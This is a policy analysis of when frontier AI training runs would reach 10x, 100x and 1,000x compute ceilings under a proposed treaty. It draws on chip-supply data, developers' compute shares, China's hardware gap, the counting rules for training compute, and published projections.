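Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. A standard run at the 10x ceiling would use 8% of these chips, and one at the 100x ceiling would use 80%. A run at the 1,000x ceiling would need eight times as many as existed. If sales keep growing at their recent pace, the world will have enough chips for the 1,000x run by early 2028. But no developer controls more than a modest share of the total, so headroom depends on how quickly the leading developers can increase their share and what happens when they can't increase it further.

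### Sales and the total stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate the number of chips sold. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and converts each chip to H100-equivalents based on its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

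Some of the chips sold have not yet been installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips are installed three months after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is six months.

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023 during a rush to buy Nvidia's H100. The total stock is the sum of everything sold so far, so its growth rate changes more slowly. The stock tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put its annual growth at 2.6x, and at that pace it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of December. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate. If sales stopped growing, the stock would still rise by about 60% in the first year and 40% in the second.

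Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth may already be slowing further, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips show no lull. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that they doubled from the second quarter to the third, reaching 2 million H100-equivalents.

The next table compares a training run at each ceiling with the world's stock of chips on the date when training compute, growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, would reach that ceiling. The last two columns assume that buyers stop raising their spending on chips, so the computing power sold grows only as fast as performance per dollar, at 1.49x a year.

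| Ceiling | H100-equivalents | Date on trend | Stock if sales grow 2.5x | Share for one run | Stock if spending is flat | Share for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.6 million | spring 2028 | 190 million | 0.9% | 120 million | 1.3% |
| 100x | 16 million | autumn 2029 | 690 million | 2.3% | 250 million | 6.5% |
| 1,000x | 160 million | early 2031 | 2.5 billion | 6% | 470 million | 34% |

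Training Grok 4 took a little over 1% of the world's stock of AI chips in mid-2025. Reaching the 10x ceiling would therefore require nothing unusual, and even the 1,000x ceiling is physically possible in 2031 if chip sales keep growing. If spending stays flat, reaching the 1,000x ceiling would require one developer to use a third of the world's AI chips for three months, which no company could do while also serving customers.

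### How the leaders outgrew the supply

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. The final column shows how much compute a standard training run would use if the developer devoted all of that power to it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | FLOP in a standard run on every chip |
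|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 5.4 × 10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 4.9 × 10^27 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.9 × 10^27 |

A year ago, OpenAI already had enough chips for a training run at the 10x ceiling. Its figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or fourfold a year. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and older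 uses such as choosing advertisements.

Together the five probably used less than half of the world's operating AI chips. The rest went to smaller AI companies, to people running freely downloadable models, and to uses other than language models. OpenAI and Anthropic had between 15% and 20%, and they have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of it:

developer's growth = growth in supply × growth in share

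In 2025 OpenAI's computing power quadrupled while the world's stock tripled, so its share grew by a third, which can't continue indefinitely. In an illustration from a May 2026 Epoch AI study, the two companies start with 20% of the stock and these growth rates continue. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow little faster than the world's supply unless investment across the industry accelerates enormously.

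Supply has since grown more slowly than the threefold rate in that illustration. At 2.5x a year, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share would have to grow 1.6-fold annually to sustain fourfold growth, rising from 20% at the end of 2025 to 80% by the end of 2028. Their share may stop growing before then, because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI chips and have their own models to train. That may leave OpenAI and Anthropic with little more than the other two-thirds.

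The argument's arithmetic is hard to fault. Its weak point, when applied to a ceiling, is that it infers the growth of a developer's largest run from the growth of its total computing. A developer whose total grew only 2.5x a year could still grow its largest run faster for a while by giving that run a larger share of its chips.

### A slowdown in two stages

Suppose the largest run grows by a factor of g₁ a year for s years, and by a smaller factor g₂ after that. A ceiling that the frontier hasn't reached by then lasts

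t = s + log(L ÷ (C × g₁^s)) ÷ log(g₂)

If the frontier grows fourfold a year for two and a half years, it rises 32-fold, passing the 10x ceiling after 1.7 years. If it then grows 2.5x a year, it takes another 1.2 years to grow the further 3.1x needed to reach the 100x ceiling, or 3.8 years to grow the 31x needed to reach the 1,000x ceiling.

| Growth in the largest run | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
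|---|---|---|---|
| 4x throughout | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4x for 3.5 years, then 2.5x | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 4x for 2.5 years, then 2.5x | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 4x for 1.5 years, then 2.5x | 1.7 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 4x for 2.5 years, then 1.49x | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.1 |

The slowdown adds no headroom under the 10x ceiling in most of these cases, and at most a few weeks in the rest. If supply keeps growing 2.5x, the slowdown adds up to a year under the 100x ceiling and up to almost two years under the 1,000x ceiling. If buyers stop raising their spending, as in the last row, the headroom under the highest ceiling more than doubles.

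The latest the change could come is probably around mid-2029, two and a half years after December 2026. If supply grew 2.5x a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 90% of the world's AI chips by then. A more gradual slowdown starting in 2028 seems more likely, which would put the answer between the third and fourth rows.

### What limits production

Supply could also grow more slowly than 2.5x. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Taiwan's TSMC makes the logic dies for the leading American designs and joins them to the memory, a step called advanced packaging. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each input Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consume.

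| Input | Share taken by the four designers | Shortage | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 80% to 85% after expansion in 2025 | late 2024 to early 2025 | about half a year |
| High-bandwidth memory | nearly all in late 2025 | 2025 to 2027 | about three years |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | about 11% in 2024 and 2025 | expected in the next few years | two to four years for a new factory |

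The first two entries in the last column are how long the shortages have lasted or should last. The packaging shortage eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Memory then became the constraint, partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. All three memory manufacturers have effectively sold out. The four designers now spend about two-thirds of their component budgets on memory, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines.

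Logic chips have been easier to get, because AI companies can outbid phone and PC makers for capacity at the same factories. They can do this only until AI has taken most of that capacity. If the four designers started from 11% of today's leading-edge capacity and doubled their use of wafers every year, they would need all of it in a little over three years. Demand for this capacity will rise as Nvidia moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process with Rubin, and as packages get bigger. TSMC plans packages in 2028 with about two and a half times the area of this year's largest.

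New factories for logic and memory chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and delivery usually takes a year or more. A shortage of these machines would be harder to overcome than the other shortages, because once AI companies are buying most of the factories' output, they can't relieve it by outbidding phone makers.

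Forecasts based on memory production can be used to check the sales trend. In a report on Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028, or growth of 2.1x a year. It also assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% to 44%. If other designers got as much computing out of each gigabyte as Nvidia, total output would grow about 2.3x a year. Using 2.3x for the second stage of the example above gives 3.9 years for the 100x ceiling and 6.6 for the 1,000x ceiling, so the memory shortage adds only a few months of headroom.

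But that forecast probably overstates the chips' computing power, because it too gives credit for 4-bit speed. If Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips for 2026 were all Blackwells, they would equal only about 15 million H100s at 16-bit precision.

Manufacturing also gives some warning of a large run. A chip is finished about five months after work starts on its memory wafer, installation can take another three months, and a standard run lasts three more. Inspectors who monitored wafer production would see the chips for a record run almost a year before the run finished, although they couldn't tell which developer would use them.

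### When a Chinese developer would reach the ceilings

All these dates are for the world's leading developer, which is very likely American. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI. At that share, China would have about 5 million of 50 million H100-equivalents, spread among many companies. TIME reports that China has plenty of electricity but is limited for now by its supply of chips.

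US export controls keep the best Nvidia chips, and the machines needed to make equivalent chips, out of China, at least officially. Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, should produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Its Ascend 950 is only about half as fast as an H100, and the year's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts that at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell the chips worldwide because demand in China is so strong, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

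Even this output depends on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before the United States tightened its controls in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, is projected to expand from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese memory alone. In an optimistic scenario, the figure reaches 12 to 18 million in 2030. Smuggled memory would help, but Chinese factories probably won't have advanced lithography machines of their own until after 2030.

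Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). They base this on the site's cooling capacity and Huawei's past chip sales. Satellite images show four completed buildings with enough cooling for AI servers, and blurred fan blades or water vapour on three of them suggest that the equipment was running. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

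A standard run at Horinger would use about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of Grok 4's total. At that rate, the site would need almost five years to reach the 10x ceiling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still less than a tenth of what a standard run at that ceiling requires.

Software problems also make it harder to train models on Chinese chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers couldn't get a run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. There has been some progress since. The delivery company Meituan has said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If those accelerators were as fast as Huawei's 910C, a 90-day run would provide about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

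Foreign chips are the quicker route. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, so that forecast may be out of date. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Those chips would amount to 400,000 to 670,000 H100-equivalents at $15,000 to $25,000 each, or roughly half to three-quarters of Huawei's output this year.

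A change in US export policy could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so just over half of those chips would be enough for a training run at the 10x ceiling.

The table gives rough dates for two kinds of Chinese developer. One rents chips abroad and can put a fifth of the foreign capacity open to Chinese companies into a single run. The other relies on Huawei, whose output matches the optimistic scenario for 2030, and puts a tenth of a year's output into one run. The table assumes that both supplies then grow 2.5x a year.

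| Developer | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leader, 4x for 2.5 years, then 2.5x | 1.7 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Chinese developer renting abroad | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Chinese developer using Huawei chips | 3.6 | 6.2 | 8.7 |

These assumptions are generous to China. Grok 4 used about 1% of a year's world chip sales, so devoting a tenth of Huawei's output to one model would be exceptional. If Huawei made only 5 million H100-equivalents in 2030, each date in the bottom row would be more than a year later.

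The gap would affect negotiations. If a 10x ceiling were adopted now, American developers would reach it in mid-2028, and Chinese developers that depend on Huawei would have about two more years to catch up in the size of their training runs. American negotiators would probably object to that, while the Chinese side would give up very little before 2030. But the American lead in capability is much smaller than the lead in chips. TIME cites an average lag of seven months for Chinese language models, and adds that these models may be competitive partly because they were trained on the outputs of more capable ones.

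The Chinese government could also pool the country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the computing power concentrated in a single project is what counts, and describes a scenario in which China makes up for some of its shortage by concentrating its own. A run at the 10x ceiling would take about a third of the chips now in the country, if engineers could make so many different chip models work together across dozens of sites. A run at the 100x ceiling would take three times as many chips as China has.

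## How much of a developer's computing goes into one run

A ceiling applies to a single model, while figures for chips, power and spending mostly describe whole companies. They are connected by

size of a run = total capacity × share given to the run × duration

Under the standard run's assumptions, each H100-equivalent contributes about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents a year ago and, with its spending on compute tripling, probably has around 5 million now. Pretraining GPT-6 Astra used about 250,000, or 5% of that number. If OpenAI gave a third of its present chips to one run for 90 days, the run would pass the 10x ceiling.

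Developers can change the share and the duration much faster than the total. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) report in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. They also point out that the company doesn't disclose in its stock-market filing how much of that capacity has arrived or is in use, so outsiders can't be sure even of the total.

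### How long a run lasts

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI took language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest at the time, and found 38 with an estimated training time. It fitted an exponential trend and got growth of 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. (The 1.53x in the earlier breakdown of growth comes from a different sample, the ten largest models of any kind since 2018.)

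This can't continue for long. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more days of training, but on worse hardware and with worse methods. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. For a run of d years, the result is then proportional to

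d × (3 × 1.35)^(−d)

This is largest when d = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A developer would do better to start any longer run later. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the trend in run length continues, runs will reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

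The formula also suggests that developers have little reason to train up to the limit. A three-month run gets 67% of the best possible result and a six-month run gets 94%, so the last two and a half months add only 6% while tying up chips that could be used for something else. The limit gets shorter when methods improve faster, and would be less than six months if they improved sixfold a year.

If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, fivefold yearly growth in training compute falls to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6x.

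| Run length | Growth in compute | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 5x | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Stops growing in May 2027 | 5x, then 3.6x | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Has already stopped | 3.6x | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The slowdown adds about a year under the highest ceiling and a few months under the lowest. Developers could offset the slowdown by adding chips, which Epoch AI thinks they could do even during a run, with some engineering effort.

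### What the rest of the computing does

Developers divide their computing between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, running finished models, mostly for customers. The best evidence on the split is their spending on each.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
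| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are the most reliable because they come from stock-market prospectuses. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic come largely from press reports. OpenAI's 2024 total is partly a guess, since its accounts spread $1 billion a year of research compute over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed this meant two years.

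The even split for OpenAI in 2025 may understate R&D. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the company's audited accounts show payments of $17.2 billion to Microsoft that year. Of that, $10.59 billion, or 62%, was for R&D, and $6.05 billion was a cost of revenue. But OpenAI also rented computing from other companies, so the split for all its computing could be different. A range of 50% to 60% for R&D seems fair.

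Only a small part of R&D compute goes into the final runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They estimated each model's training compute, converted it into dollars, and compared the total with the company's R&D spending one quarter earlier. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 came to about 7% of its total compute spending, including inference.

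These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look at results. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 10% of R&D spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

Experiments take so much computing because a failed large run is very expensive. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said developers need experiments to be sure of their methods before committing to a long pretraining run. A company that follows the leaders might be able to skip some of this work and put more of its computing into final runs, but three companies are too few to settle whether this happens. MiniMax's high share fits the idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and about 40% of MiniMax's training compute went into a single video model.

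A run can use a small share of a developer's computing over a whole year but a large share while it is under way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in mid-2024. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that year and 386,000 at the end, so it had perhaps 200,000 during the run. GPT-4.5 would then have used 20% to 50% of them. Astra's pretraining used only about a tenth of the computing OpenAI probably had in the first half of 2026.

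The share varies just as much among other developers. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed model of 2025, on 32,000 H100s. That was about 13% of the capacity of Meta's AI lab, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts at about 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, which would have required 200,000 chips for 51 days, nearly all of the roughly 203,000 that xAI had at the end of 2024. xAI had roughly as many chips as Anthropic and about half as many as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, yet it produced the largest run with a published estimate, so the developer with the most chips won't necessarily be the first to reach a ceiling.

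### Moving a larger share into one run

The next table shows how large a standard run a developer with 5 million H100-equivalents could do today, and when it would reach each ceiling if it kept giving the same share of its computing to its largest run. Capacity grows fourfold a year for two and a half years and 2.5-fold a year after that, as in the chip-supply example above.

| Share of chips in one run | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
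|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250,000 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 1.25 million | 3.9 × 10^27 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 33% | 1.67 million | 5.2 × 10^27 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 million | 7.8 × 10^27 | 0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Raising one run's share of a developer's chips from 5% to 33% uses up all the headroom under the 10x ceiling and about half of it under the 100x ceiling. Extending a run from 90 days to 8.6 months also uses up headroom, because it multiplies the run's total compute by 2.9. A developer using only 10% of its chips could then reach 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, just short of the 10x ceiling.

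Putting a larger share of a developer's computing into one run gives only a one-time gain, since the share cannot exceed 100%. After that shift, the largest run again grows only as fast as the developer's total computing capacity.

If R&D has half of a developer's chips, a three-month run on a quarter of the total would take half of R&D's chips. That would hurt other R&D work, but it is within the range for GPT-4.5. A run on a third of the total would take two-thirds of R&D's chips, and most experiments would have to wait. Using much more than a third would mean turning away customers, which is hard for a company that needs the revenue to pay for its chips.

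Location is another obstacle. OpenAI's Abilene site has about a million H100-equivalents, or 20% of the assumed total, so a run that used a larger share would have to span several sites.

A developer can't freely use capacity it has rented to others. SpaceX has rented 110,000 GPUs to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month, on top of what it rents to Anthropic. To use that capacity for its own run, SpaceX would have to get out of the contracts or wait for them to end.

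I expect the share to rise from Astra's level if OpenAI and its rivals find large runs worthwhile again, but to stay well below half. A rush to start large runs before a treaty takes effect could push it higher for a while.

### What counts towards the total

How close a model is to a ceiling also depends on which computations the treaty counts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for counting only pretraining. They reasoned that the known relationships between compute and performance describe pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so regulators would have to keep measuring it. They were discussing thresholds for selecting models for scrutiny, and a rough count was good enough for that purpose in 2024.

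But under a ceiling, it would let developers shift work into reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Even when a rule includes reinforcement learning, an hour of it on the same chips adds fewer FLOP to the count than an hour of pretraining. The model spends much of this stage generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently. If a 90-day run divided its time equally between pretraining at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 15%, it would use about 30% fewer FLOP than the standard run. At fivefold yearly growth, this difference would add nearly three months of headroom.

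Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. If all of the training text is generated by a model three times as large as the one being trained, generating it takes as much compute as the training. Developers also discard some of what they generate, which increases the compute further.

Aguirre's definition also counts the training of the larger model, or teacher, that generated the data. This closes a loophole, but it has the odd result that a small copy can be illegal when its more capable teacher is legal. If a developer trains a teacher with 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, just under the 10x ceiling, and then a copy with another 2 × 10^26, the copy's total exceeds the ceiling.

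Successive updates are the easiest loophole to overlook. If the rule counts only the compute added since the last release, a developer could use 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a base model and the same amount for each of four updates. The final model would have taken 10^28 FLOP to train, twice the 10x ceiling, but no release would have broken the rule.

To see how much this matters, take one project with the following parts:

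- **Pretraining:** a model that uses 2 trillion parameters per token trains on 200 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP.
- **Reinforcement learning:** this takes half as much again, or 1.2 × 10^27.
- **Synthetic data:** a teacher that uses 4 trillion parameters per token writes 100 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps half. Writing them takes 0.8 × 10^27.
- **The teacher's own training:** 2 × 10^27.
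- **An update six months later:** 0.8 × 10^27.

Each row of the table counts one more part of the developer's computing. The last column shows how much sooner the developer would reach a fixed ceiling than if only pretraining counted, assuming every part grows fivefold a year.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | 10x ceiling | Months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2.4 × 10^27 | under | 0 |
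| Plus reinforcement learning | 3.6 × 10^27 | under | 3 |
| Plus synthetic data | 4.4 × 10^27 | under | 5 |
| Plus the teacher's training | 6.4 × 10^27 | over | 7 |
| Plus the update | 7.2 × 10^27 | over | 8 |

If the rule left out the teacher but counted the update, the first release, at 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP, would be legal, but the updated model, at 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP, would exceed the ceiling.

None of these rules includes experiments, and including them would have a much larger effect. Final runs were about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024, so counting all R&D could raise the total up to tenfold and use up all 1.4 years of headroom under the 10x ceiling.

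Much of the difference disappears if negotiators measure the existing frontier by the same rule as the ceiling, because a broad count then raises both numbers. The rest comes from changes in how developers train. Suppose that reinforcement learning uses half as much compute as pretraining at signing and twice as much two years later. If pretraining compute grows 25-fold over those two years, the total grows 50-fold. A projection from pretraining alone would put the date when developers reach the ceiling about five months too late.

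A broad rule is also harder to enforce, because chips do much the same work when generating training data as when serving customers. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log the GPU-hours of every job and record whether each inference job's output is used in training. In their example disclosure, 2% of a company's computing goes to customer requests whose outputs later help train a model. For a company with 5 million H100-equivalents, that would be at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP every 90 days, or 6% of the 10x ceiling. Inspectors could probably ignore that amount, but only if they could confirm from the logs that it was still that small.

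## Full projections and how earlier ones fared

A training run needs money, electricity and chips, and the scarcest of them limits its size. Several studies combine these limits in a single projection. Most of them imply that the largest run will reach the 10x ceiling between 2026 and 2028, but their dates for the 1,000x ceiling range from 2029 to about 2040. None of the studies uses these exact ceilings, so most of the dates below come from interpolating between published figures or extending them at the study's own growth rate.

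### Four limits on a run in 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. For most of the limits on growth, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the share one developer might get, then calculated the largest training run that share would allow. They assumed runs would last two to nine months.

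| Limit | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Ceilings that even the low estimate allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 10x |
| Power across US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 10x |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 10x and 100x |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 10x and 100x |
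| Communication delay | no fixed supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | all three |

They concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. A run that size is four times the 100x ceiling but less than half the 1,000x ceiling.

The power estimate assumes that US data centres will grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would get 8 GW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need only 6 GW, because the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient as those that trained Llama 3.1, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long.

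At that rate, reaching the 1,000x ceiling would take 15 GW of power. If AI's power supply kept growing by 47% a year and chip efficiency by 28% a year, as the researchers assumed, a developer would have enough by about the end of 2031.

The weakest assumption is that the run would last three times as long as Llama 3.1's 72 days, which is more than seven months. A 90-day run of the same size would need about 14 GW. The 80% share is also generous. Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, a later analysis, puts training at only about a third of AI's power use, with experiments and inference taking the rest. If the largest company could put only a third of its power into one run, it would have 3.3 GW, enough for about 10^29 FLOP, which would still be twice the 100x ceiling.

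The chip estimate has held up well. In the median case, one run could use 100 million H100-equivalents. If a developer had 20% of the world's chips and used 80% of those for training, that run would require a world stock of about 600 million. Sales are on course to bring the stock to that level in 2029.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, 30 times the largest known training dataset at the time. Under a common rule of thumb, developers increase a model's parameters in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run at the 1,000x ceiling would have to get the rest of its data from images, audio and video.

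Communication delay limits a training run because data must pass through a model's layers in order, which sets a minimum time for each update. Developers can process more tokens per update, but beyond a certain number the extra tokens help less. Even the low estimate for this limit is six times the 1,000x ceiling.

These projections concern what is feasible, and the researchers left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. In September 2025 the follow-up, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, again concluded that growth would probably continue to 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth might depart from the trend.

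Fourfold growth from Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, would reach the three ceilings in early 2028, autumn 2029 and spring 2031. Fivefold growth starting in December 2026 from Grok 4's level gives almost the same dates, because the faster growth makes up for the lower starting point.

### Projections that limit spending

Scharre (2024) projected the largest training run with and without limits on spending and hardware, in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank CNAS. Both projections start from GPT-4 in 2022, with training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of $50 million.

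| Projection | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, FLOP | 2.3 × 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^29 | 1.0 × 10^31 | 3.5 × 10^32 |
| Trend, cost | $280 million | $3.6 billion | $50 billion | $600 billion | $8 trillion |
| With limits, FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^29 |
| With limits, cost | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |

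On the trend, compute doubles every seven months and costs double every 9.7 months. In the limited version, the doubling time for costs grows by 1.5 months each year, so after t years the number of doublings is

8 × ln((9.7 + 1.5t) ÷ 9.7)

Performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years at first, but its growth slows from 2027 and stops by 2035, when transistors might approach the size of an atom. Scharre called the taper in spending arbitrary and offered neither version as a prediction.

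The trend reaches the three ceilings in 2026, 2028 and 2030. With the limits, the dates for the lower two are about 2028 and 2032. The date for the 1,000x ceiling falls beyond the end of the table, but extending the formula puts it around 2039. The limits therefore add less than two years for the lowest ceiling and about nine for the highest.

The late dates now look too cautious. Scharre assumed that a large company could spend at most tens of billions of dollars a year, and that only a government could spend more. The four big cloud companies together expect capital expenditure of more than $700 billion this year. The limited projection allows $4.3 billion for a training run in 2030, which is less than a tenth of OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

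Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a much wider range of spending. The researchers multiplied the cost of the largest computing cluster by the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the training run. They started with a cluster worth about $3 billion in early 2025.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | What happens | First run above 10^28 FLOP |
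|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | AI disappoints, and spending levels off once current projects are complete | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | training compute grows 4.6x a year | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | investors expect AI to automate much of the economy | 2027 |

A 33-fold difference in spending by 2030 changes the date of the first run above 10^28 FLOP by only two years, because the scenarios have had little time to diverge by then. The dates for reaching the 1,000x ceiling are much further apart. The aggressive scenario reaches it in 2029 or 2030 and the median one around 2031. The conservative scenario would reach it around 2040, because its growth eventually depends on better chips and slightly longer runs.

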